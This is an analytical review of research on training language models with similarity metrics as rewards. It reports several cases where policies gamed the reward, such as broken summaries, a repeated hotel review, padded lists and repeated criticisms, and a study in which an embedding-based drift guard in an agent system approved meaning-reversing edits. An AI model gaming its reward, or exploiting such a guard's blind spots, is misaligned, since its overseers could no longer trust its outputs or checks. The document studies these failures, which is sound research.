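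Training on BLEU raised both BLEU and ROUGE-2. Training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 by a quarter and cut BLEU by more than a quarter. The ROUGE-2 score measured only recall, so longer or looser headlines may explain why it rose while BLEU fell. Both metrics measure overlap, so neither shows which headlines a reader would prefer. In one sample, the article reported a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy unless it took radical measures, but MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which states the condition as a fact.

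### Higher BLEU, unchanged human ratings

A year later, Google's engineers tried the idea on a far larger system and had people judge the result. The English–French model in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) learned from 36 million sentence pairs, first through next-word training on 96 graphics processors for about six days, then with GLEU as the reward for about three more. For each source sentence, the engineers sampled 15 translations and subtracted the mean reward from each translation's reward, as GRPO does. They also kept the next-word objective at a small weight, typically 0.017, to stabilise training.

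People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The two neural systems each combined eight models.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Reward training raised BLEU by 0.81 but didn't improve the human ratings. The engineers offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. The first two are plausible. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one gained 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would add only about 0.14 points, which noise could hide in a sample of 500. The result therefore doesn't prove that reward training failed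 to improve quality. Google still left it out of its next experiments, on production data, because the results "cast doubt on whether RL improves the real translation quality".

The same experiments suggest that some of the BLEU gain came from leaving out less of the source text. A translation model searches for a highly probable sentence, which favours short sentences because every added word lowers the probability. Google corrected for this with two adjustments to the search, one for length and one for source words that the translation had skipped. On the development set, reward training raised BLEU by 1.7 without those adjustments (from 30.3 to 32.0) and by 0.8 with the best settings for each model (from 31.4 to 32.2). About half of the gain therefore overlapped with a simple correction for missing text. Covering the whole sentence is a real improvement, so this half isn't gaming, but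 it didn't require reinforcement learning. On English–German, reward training raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development set and lowered it by 0.07 on the test set.

### The best ROUGE and the worst readability

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found a far wider gap between score and quality. They trained a network on 287,113 articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection, first on next words and then with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking its most probable word. If the sampled summary scored higher on ROUGE-L, training made it more probable, and if it scored lower, less probable. A further model minimised a mixture of the two losses:

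$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{ML}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

Here L_RL is the loss from the reward and L_ML is the next-word loss. L_RL shrinks as the two summaries' scores get closer, which makes the weight of 0.0016 on L_ML less negligible than it looks. If the scores differ by 0.05 in ROUGE-L, the reward term has about thirty times the weight of the next-word term, rather than the roughly six hundred times given by the coefficients alone.

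Paulus and colleagues then showed summaries of 100 test articles to five people each, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

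This is gaming as Skalse and colleagues define it. Training moved the policy from the first row to the second, which scored higher on ROUGE-L but which readers ranked lower. The summaries were less polished and also captured the important parts of the articles less well.

One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the start in Bahrain. The reward-only summary opens with a good sentence taken almost word for word from the article, but later becomes incoherent: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ends with the one-word sentences "In" and "And". It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the next-word model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's. Paulus and colleagues report that the reward-only model's most common fault was short, cut-off sentences near the end of its summaries.

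The padding rule from the previous section also holds for ROUGE-L and explains the stray words. Adding a name or "in" raises the expected score if it has a fair chance of lengthening the word sequence shared with the reference, even if it completes no sentence. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

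Mu and Lim later deliberately built broken summaries that scored high on ROUGE. Training alone had led this network to produce a milder version of them. But the network was small by current standards and trained only on news summaries, and a large language model would sample such fragments far less often.

In the mixed model, the next-word loss partly served the same purpose as the KL penalty in later methods, since it kept the network close to text that people had written. It lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points on CNN/DailyMail and by only 0.2 on a *New York Times* collection. It did not prevent false statements. The mixed model's summary of the Bahrain article includes the fluent but unsupported claim that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The next-word model also made false statements, so the reward did not introduce this fault.

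### Rewards learned from human judgements

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, tested whether ROUGE could identify good summaries, using 500 news articles with four machine-written summaries and one human-written summary each. Five crowdworkers had rated every summary. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and was among the top two for its article. Of the summaries ROUGE-L identified as good, 39% met this definition, compared with about 41% for BLEU and METEOR. Random picks could do about as well, since at most two in five summaries can meet the definition, ties aside.

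They then trained a replacement on the 2,500 ratings. It reads the article and the summary, without any reference, and returns a number r. Training fits these numbers so that

$$P(\text{summary } i \text{ beats summary } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

agrees with which of the two summaries people rated higher. On summaries held out from its training, 56% of the ones it picked out as good were good.

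Böhm and colleagues used this learned reward to train NeuralTD, a system that builds summaries from whole sentences of the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles, and those of two systems trained on ROUGE, on a scale from 1 to 3.

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 41.5 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 1.66 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 18.2 | 36.6 | 2.27 |
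| NeuralTD | Learned | 39.6 | 18.1 | 36.5 | 2.52 |

All three ROUGE scores rank the systems in the reverse of the raters' order. ExtAbsRL's summaries were about ten tokens longer than the others, and Böhm and colleagues cite evidence that longer summaries get higher ROUGE F1 scores at these lengths. Four of its 30 summaries also contained redundant sentences, which readers disliked. But the three systems differ in more than their rewards. NeuralTD, for instance, received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, which tend to hold the main news.

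A narrower test changed only the reward, using the version of ExtAbsRL that rephrases the sentences it selects. Training this version on the learned reward instead of ROUGE lowered its ROUGE-L from 38.5 to 37.5 but raised its average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20. The summary from the model trained on the learned reward received the higher rating for 75% of the documents, and the summary from the ROUGE-trained model did for 15%. The test had only three raters and 20 documents, but a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0057).

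Researchers at OpenAI measured how far optimisation against each kind of reward could go before it stopped helping. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they worked with posts from the forum Reddit and hired people to compare summaries in pairs. For the test on ROUGE they did no reinforcement learning. A model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote N summaries of a post, a program kept the one with the highest score, and people compared it with a human-written reference. Raising N, up to 2,048, increases the pressure on the metric without changing the model's weights. The KL divergence of this procedure from the original model is

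$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 6.6 for N = 2,048. As N grew, the summaries with the best ROUGE scores improved slightly, then got worse. Selection by a learned reward model kept improving for longer and reached a substantially higher rate of human preference.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries got better. When people compared two summaries by a model trained only on human-written examples, ROUGE gave the one they preferred a higher score about 57% of the time. For pairs from a model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still scored the preferred summary higher 62% of the time. A metric can therefore be somewhat useful as a reward early in training and useless later.

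The researchers trained several policies against an early version of the learned reward, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavy training the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with human preferences. Later reward models were still biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The reward model did well on the kind of error that ROUGE handles worst. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves nearly all the words in place, it scored the original higher 97% of the time.

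### Whether the reward did the work

These studies all assume that the reward steered the training, but research on translation cast doubt on this. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) noted that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on the stronger systems of the time. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) argued that even the reported gains might have little to do with the reward.

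A trained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words at each step, so sampling mostly returns words the model already favours. REINFORCE with positive rewards then raises the probability of whatever the model samples, making it more confident in its existing choices. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect.

REINFORCE can make a likely word likelier even when the reward doesn't favour it. In a two-word example, a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and both earn a reward of 1. When the model samples the likely word, REINFORCE raises that word's logit, the score that determines its probability, in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. When the model samples the unlikely word, REINFORCE lowers the likely word's logit in proportion to 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. But nine updates in ten make the likely word likelier, and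 a short training run may end before the model samples the unlikely word and the larger correction occurs.

In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, Choshen and colleagues gave the correct token a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens a reward of 1, and all others 0. After 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable. In their real translation model, when the correct token was not already the most probable, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

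They then trained a German–English model twice, once with a reward based on BLEU and once with a reward of 1 for every output. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with the BLEU-based reward and to 30.72 with the constant one.

If this held generally, the policy would have little opportunity to game BLEU, because it would hardly respond to BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the model had nothing left to learn from data it had already been trained on. They trained two models on German–English TED talks, one that had already been trained on those talks and one that had been trained on other text. The figures are BLEU scores on TED talks.

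| Further training on TED talks | Model that knew the talks | Model from other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Next-word training on the references | – | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training samples several translations of a sentence, here five, and shifts probability towards the higher-scoring ones. The gains in the first column are all small, much as Choshen and colleagues had found. In the second column, the BLEU reward makes a difference of up to 6.7 points. A constant reward adds nothing there, even though it sharpened the model's probabilities more than the BLEU reward did, so sharpening alone can't explain the gains.

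The table also shows that allowing negative rewards helps. Plain BLEU gives even bad samples some reward. Subtracting an average makes the rewards for the worse samples negative, so the model learns to avoid them, and this added almost two points in the second column. GRPO always subtracts the group's mean, so a constant reward cannot produce the effect in the two-word example.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured success in BLEU and used no human raters, so their results show whether a policy follows its reward, but not whether the translations improved. The last row matters when choosing a similarity grader, because such a grader needs reference answers, and next-word training on those references gave a higher BLEU than any reward computed from them. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think the case for reinforcement learning is strongest in tasks that have a reward signal but no references.

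### Learned metrics and the hotel review

Translation researchers had also built metrics trained on human ratings. One of them, Google's BLEURT, uses the language model BERT to compare a translation with its reference, and its scores match human judgments more closely than BLEU's do. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested such metrics as rewards. They first trained translation models in six language directions to predict the next word, then used minimum risk training to optimise one metric at a time while tracking the others.

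On English–German, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% but reduced BLEU to zero. The score from COMET, another learned metric, which also uses the source sentence, fell from positive to strongly negative. The model had stopped translating. It produced the same German hotel review, which praises the location and staff twice, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a trivial variation of it for another 386. Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because BLEURT scores it highly whatever the reference is: 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

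Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with nearly the same wording, so the translation model could easily produce one. BLEURT's ratings and artificial examples come from related text, which may be why it doesn't penalise these reviews. BARTScore scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. Training a German–English model on BARTScore led it to repeat "Mallorca!". When Yan and colleagues used only the probability of the reference given the translation, they instead found universal suffixes, which the model could add to the end of a correct translation without lowering its score.

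BLEU's errors can be predicted from its formula, but nobody could have predicted the hotel review from BLEURT's definition, and no test on ordinary translations would have contained it. The failure also depended on the language. When the model translated into English, BLEURT peaked within 550 steps, and the other metrics held steady or rose. The other metrics collapsed in the runs where BLEURT kept rising for much longer, which were English–German (5,750 steps) and English–Chinese (3,500 steps).

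Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on English–German. They added the next-word loss back in, as Paulus and colleagues had done. With 40% to 60% of the weight on BLEURT training and the rest on next-word loss, scores on the word-based metrics held steady and scores on the learned ones rose. They also combined metrics, pairing BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, so that a text exploiting one metric also had to score well on the other. Both pairs ended the repetition. The entropy of the outputs, which is low when the model repeats itself, was 6.58 for the model trained on BLEURT alone and 11.55 for both combinations. The maximum for 3,003 sentences is log₂ 3,003, also 11.55, so practically every output was different. Counting distinct outputs doesn't require a human rater, but it would miss a phrase that the model adds to otherwise different answers.

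Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET by about 14.5%. But Yan and colleagues judged all of these models by other metrics, and they acknowledge that this would not reveal a flaw shared by all the metrics. BLEURT and BERTScore both build on BERT, so those two could plausibly share one. Training on COMET alone improved most of the learned metrics and lowered BLEU by 15%. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards correct paraphrases, which BLEU undervalues, though only human raters could confirm it.

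Both remedies leave the metrics unchanged. *RIVAL* (2025) instead applies iterative and adversarial optimisation to reinforcement learning for translation. In adversarial training generally, the scoring model keeps learning from the policy's latest outputs, so a hotel review that once scored well becomes an example of a bad translation. This approach can correct an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it, and it still needs an independent way to tell that the new outputs are worse.

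## Word-overlap rewards for current language models

The summariser that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L ended one summary with "In" and "And". It had learned to write from a single collection of news articles. Current language models rarely write such fragments, but they could still raise an overlap score with fluent text. Two experiments from mid-2025, both involving the researcher Yapei Chang, tested overlap rewards on current models and reached opposite results.

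### ROUGE-L and BERTScore on instruction-trained models

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Both were "instruct" versions, which Alibaba had already trained to answer requests. The roughly 29,500 training prompts came from three collections: questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with users' replies as references; instructions answered by an older OpenAI model; and web documents paired with instructions that a language model had written to match them.

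They trained each model with GRPO and a KL penalty, using one of four rewards in each run. The first two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third was a general 3-billion-parameter reward model that scores an answer without a reference. The fourth was their own grader, PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter language model that reads the reference and the answer and predicts a quality rating. They had trained it on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5. For comparison, they also trained the models to predict the next word of the references.

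GPT-4 then rated the answers to more than 3,000 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Four of the researchers did the same for 150 prompts, but only for answers from the 3B models, and without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 rating | 3B, GPT-4 rating | 3B, human rating | 3B, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
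| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Next-word training | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

Both similarity rewards made both models worse, according to GPT-4's ratings. The smaller model declined more. The share of its answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 39% to 9% with ROUGE-L and to 6.5% with BERTScore.

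When a prompt asked the 3B models to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, the ones trained on similarity tended to define each term instead of categorising them. This failure was very different from the broken summaries of 2017. A definition is likely to share words with the reference answer, as is a restatement of the question. ROUGE-L training also raised the share of repeated word pairs from 4.7% to 8.6%, but next-word training raised it to 8.3%, so the model may have learned some of the repetition from the references.

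The human ratings do not confirm the decline. Li and colleagues rated the two similarity-trained 3B models slightly above the starting model, but with only 150 prompts the differences could be due to chance. Their figures also contain an error, because PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three collections (3.5 to 3.6). No human rated the 1.5B models, for which GPT-4's ratings fell sharply. The human ratings do show a clear case of gaming by the 3B model trained with the general reward model. That reward model favored length, and within 60 training steps the 3B model was filling its entire 1,024-token limit. GPT-4 gave these answers its highest rating for any trained model, while the human raters put them well below the starting model's.

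For the 3B models, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. Li and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak for the models to learn much. GRPO rescales small differences in reward, so they don't by themselves weaken the updates. But if the answers in a group differ more in incidental wording than in quality, small differences can make their ranking close to arbitrary.

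### BLEU on base models

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, wanted a cheap substitute for reward models, and first checked whether BLEU ranks chat answers as people do. They took about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one. With reference answers from five strong language models, BLEU chose the same answer as the user 74.2% of the time, compared with about 77% for two reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look quite different. The two answers in each pair came from different models, and the pairs excluded ties, so they were probably easier to rank than eight answers from one policy.

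Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, an open collection that includes a response to each prompt. People wrote 45% of these responses, and language models wrote the rest. The starting model answered every prompt, and the researchers kept the 5,000 on which its BLEU score was lowest. They then ran GRPO for one pass over those prompts, with eight answers per prompt and the Tulu 3 response as the only reference. They smoothed BLEU to avoid scores of zero.

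The two Qwen models were "base" versions, which were trained to continue text but had not had Alibaba's instruction training. When asked for headlines about bio-energy, the 7B base model produced an unrelated programming exercise with some Korean in it. The Llama-3.1-8B base model was even weaker, so it was first trained on next-word prediction using the 50,000 examples. GPT-4.1 mini judged the results on four sets of user requests. The table gives the average score out of 100.

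| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Next-word training, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Next-word training, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's instruct version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models and came close to the results of training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which takes up to 48 times as long to score an answer. The comparison with a random reward rules out the possibility that GRPO would have improved the Qwen models whatever scores the grader returned. Choshen and colleagues had raised a similar suspicion about older translation systems.

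One pass of next-word training took far fewer update steps than GRPO. When Chang and colleagues matched the number of steps, next-word training on the same references beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found the same for translation. A team that already has good references may therefore gain nothing from turning them into a BLEU reward.

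Chang and colleagues also measured factual accuracy separately, which Li and colleagues did not. A program split the 7B models' answers into individual claims and checked each against web search results. On two sets of questions, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the models trained with a reward model or with one pass of next-word training. On a third set, it matched the reward-model version. This is encouraging, given that leaving out a "not" barely changes a BLEU score. But the program checks only whether the claims are supported, so an answer can score well without addressing the question. The comparison also did not include the starting model.

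Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained 7B models, again without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or equally good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%, preferring the reward-model-trained model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The two models' answers were probably of similar quality, though the raters did not agree closely.

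After BLEU training, the Qwen 7B model opened 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3B model opened 52% that way. The phrase occurs in under 1% of the references, so it could hardly have raised the BLEU score. Models trained on the reward model similarly began to use "Sure!" often. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency left over from pretraining. Checking whether a new phrase appears in the references is a quick way to tell whether an overlap reward could have reinforced it.

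### Gaming by saying more

Two 2026 projects report much plainer gaming. Both scored how well a list of items matched a reference list, rather than counting shared words, and in both the policy learned to raise its score by listing more items.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a model that reads two answers, writes a critique and names the better one. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a critic can often be right for bad reasons. The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human critique, and used another language model to extract and match the points.

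Before training, they tested several versions of this reward on 49 critiques that they had labelled as sound or unsound. The most accurate version used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made, and it agreed with 46 of the 49 labels. But when they trained the critic on recall, it wrote more and more criticisms to cover whatever the human might have said, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. The test could not reveal this problem because it contained only critiques written before anyone was optimising recall.

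Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which penalises points the human did not make, and counted only the core arguments. F1 worked for longer, but late in extended training the critic began repeating identical criticisms. Its answers grew very long, its reward for critiques rose, and its verdicts got worse.

A simple calculation suggests how repetition can increase the reward. Suppose the human made two points and the critic made two, one of which matches. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5, and the critic gets no reward because the score must be above 0.5. If the critic makes the matching point three times and the matching model counts each one, precision rises to 3/4 and F1 to 0.6, which earns the full reward. BLEU's clipping is meant to prevent repetition from raising the score in this way. Wang and colleagues added a rough equivalent by instructing the matching model to check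 for repeated arguments first. With the final reward, their 7B critic averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the reward for critiques. The 63.4% is calculated from the paper's seven scores, which do not support its printed average of 64.8%.

The second case comes from emotion recognition. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a short video and list the emotions a person shows, using any words. The reward compares the list with human labels using emotion wheels, diagrams that group related feelings, so that "joyful" can match "happy". Synonyms in the list do not affect the score, but each additional word is another chance of a match. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words.

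As a repair, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words (n) than the human labels contained (m). They tried three:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n - m + 1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

If the model answers with six words and the human gave three labels, P₁, P₂ and P₃ reduce the reward to 25%, 50% and 61% of its value. All three penalties ended the overlong lists. The test score fell from 68.39 without a penalty to 67.60 with P₁, 67.79 with P₂ and 68.05 with P₃. The test uses the same metric as the reward, so part of this small drop may be the loss of points gained only by listing extra words. P₁, the strictest penalty, also made the reward deteriorate during training. P₃ is meant to be the mildest, but if the human gave a single label, log m is zero and any answer of two or more words gets no reward.

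The penalty did not eliminate this behavior on every test. When asked only whether a speaker sounded positive or negative, the model still named more specific emotions, and it scored slightly below the version without reinforcement learning on all four datasets.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Li's and Chang's experiments both tried BERTScore, so the choice of metric cannot explain all of their disagreement. In Li's experiments, BERTScore lowered GPT-4's ratings of the instruct models. In Chang's, it raised the Qwen 7B base model's score from 34.3 to 44.2, nearly the same as with BLEU. However, Chang and colleagues gave BERTScore five references per prompt, while Li and colleagues used one.

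There is better evidence that reference quality matters. Chang and colleagues trained the Qwen 7B base model on the 1,000 hardest prompts, using references from different sources. Tulu 3's own responses led to an average score of 45.3. References from o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 led to scores between 41.2 and 42.9, so references from the small, open Llama model worked nearly as well as those from much stronger models. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena, led to a score of only 34.6, no real improvement on the starting model. This was probably because Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens and the model being trained could write at most 512, so it could rarely match a whole reference.

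Using five references at once gave a score of 44.2, lower than using Tulu 3's responses alone, although one of the five was Gemini's. Before training, more references had made BLEU agree better with users' choices, but that did not improve the training results.

The references in Li's experiment may have been poor. GPT-4 gave models trained to imitate them through next-word prediction about 2.6, far below either starting model. Their scores fell most on the Reddit questions, from 3.90 to 2.19 for the 3B model and from 3.61 to 2.18 for the 1.5B model. Li and colleagues partly blame the casual and sometimes inaccurate Reddit replies. The similarity rewards also hurt the 1.5B model most on those questions. ROUGE-L lowered its score from 3.61 to 2.66 there, but only from 3.44 to 3.04 on the instructions answered by OpenAI's model. If the replies are worse than what the model already writes, rewarding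 similarity to them would make the model worse even if similarity were measured perfectly.

The explanation that fits best, though no experiment has tested it directly, is that an overlap reward helps a model that writes worse than its references and harms one that writes better. Chang and colleagues started from base models that sometimes ignored the question, while Li and colleagues started from models that already answered well. One of Li's models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, also appears in Chang's table, where it scores 39.6. BLEU training brought the corresponding base model only to 33.8, so Li's 3B model started above the level that BLEU training reached in Chang's study.

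Chang and colleagues' test of prompt difficulty supports the same conclusion. Training on 1,000 prompts where the base model already had a high BLEU score left the model at 33.4, slightly below its starting score. Training on prompts of medium difficulty gave 38.8, and on the hardest 45.3. But the hard prompts may be those the base model failed to answer at all, so this test does not isolate the effect of closeness to the references. A cleaner test would train Qwen2.5-3B and its instruct version with the same BLEU reward and references. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, or a replication of either study, in 2026. The question matters for customers of hosted services, who usually fine-tune models that already follow instructions.

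Length of training is a plausible factor, but the evidence for it is only indirect. Li's models wrote about 118,000 answers during training and Chang's wrote 40,000, so Li's had more time to drift. In Chang's study, 1,000 hard prompts worked as well as 5,000, which suggests that most of the benefit came early. Wang's critic began to repeat itself only late in a long run. Neither Li nor Chang reports how answer quality changed during a run, which would show whether an early gain later turned into a loss.

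The role of the KL penalty is conjecture, because no one compared different strengths of it under the same overlap reward. Gaming occurred with and without it. The penalty did not prevent the decline in Li's models, and Wang and colleagues' training objective also included one. In *AffectGPT-R1*, an earlier paper on the emotion model, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the penalty because it held back performance, and they saw the long word lists without it.

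The choice of judge explains part of the disagreement. For Li's 3B model, GPT-4's scores show a loss of 0.22 points from ROUGE-L training, while human ratings show a gain of 0.10. GPT-4's known bias toward long answers can't explain much of this difference, since ROUGE-L training shortened the answers by only 12 words on average. In Chang's study, human raters broadly agreed with the automatic judge that BLEU and the reward model gave similar results. The evidence for the large drop in Li's 1.5B model still comes only from GPT-4's scores.

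## Embedding similarity and its weakness on negation and factual errors

Word-overlap scores undervalue correct paraphrases such as Output B, "people whose kidneys are damaged should avoid ibuprofen". Embedding similarity is meant to solve this problem. An encoder is a neural network that reads a text and returns a list of several hundred numbers, the text's embedding, and it tends to give similar lists to texts with similar content, whatever their wording. A grader can then compare the output's embedding u with the reference's embedding v by the cosine of the angle between them:

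$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The lists for sentences with opposite meanings do not usually point in opposite directions. Suppose an encoder returned only three numbers, two for topic and phrasing and a third that is −1 if the sentence forbids the drug and +1 if it recommends it. The ibuprofen reference might be (5, 4, −1). Output A, which drops "do not", might be (5, 4, 1), and Output B might be (3, 5, −1). The cosine with the reference is then 0.952 for A and 0.939 for B, so the wrong output scores higher. The third number alone shows that A is wrong, but it is too small to outweigh the other two.

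OpenAI and Microsoft keep `cosine` out of training, but teams that run their own training can use it as a reward, and several have.

### Why encoders place a sentence near its negation

Encoders learn what words mean from the words around them. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) attributes the high cosine similarity between "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" to this method, since both sentences appear in similar contexts. Antonyms also get high similarity scores for this reason.

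Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that the field's definition of similarity adds to the problem. On the scale human annotators use for a standard benchmark, 0 means that two sentences are on different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic, and 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. The scale has no level for contradiction. This is reasonable for a search engine, because someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with kidney disease wants to find both warnings and reassurances.

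Cao took sentence pairs from that benchmark, used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether encoders placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. When people had rated the partner between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases. Even among the best paraphrases, rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in only 77.25% of cases. None of nine encoders scored the paraphrase of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" higher than the sentence's simple negation.

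However, these comparisons vary both the meaning and the amount of rewording. Cao's negations change a word or two, while the paraphrases change several, so an encoder that measured only how much the wording had changed would produce similar results.

### A guard that caught none of 56 damaging edits

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a drift guard already in use in an AI agent system. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of their embeddings falls below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 edits Frias tested that broke the meaning of an instruction. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" so that it began "Administer the study drug", and the pair scored 0.9608.

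The damaging edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, far above the alarm level. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so the guard approved those too. A higher threshold would have helped little, because the two ranges overlap almost completely. Frias measured how well a threshold could separate the two groups using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of damaging edits caught and the share of faithful rewrites passed. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best threshold, chosen with the answers already known, scored 0.573 on the first set of texts and 0.550 on the second, which came from a separate writing session.

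How badly the guard did depended on the kind of error. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random damaging edit is measured as further from its original than a random faithful rewrite is from its own. A useful guard needs a value near 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The examples, which are not from Frias's texts, alter the instruction "staff must stop ibuprofen 24 hours before surgery".

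| Error | Example | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation | staff **should** stop ibuprofen 24 hours before surgery | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity | staff must stop ibuprofen **2** hours before surgery | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | staff must **not** stop ibuprofen 24 hours before surgery | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Swapped entity | staff must stop **paracetamol** 24 hours before surgery | – | – |

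Negation is the best-known weakness of embeddings, but it was not the worst one here. In the first set, every weakened obligation scored as more similar to its original than any faithful rewrite did. Frias gives no figure for swapped entities, but a different drug name is as small an edit as a different number, so there is little reason to expect this encoder to handle swapped names better than changed numbers.

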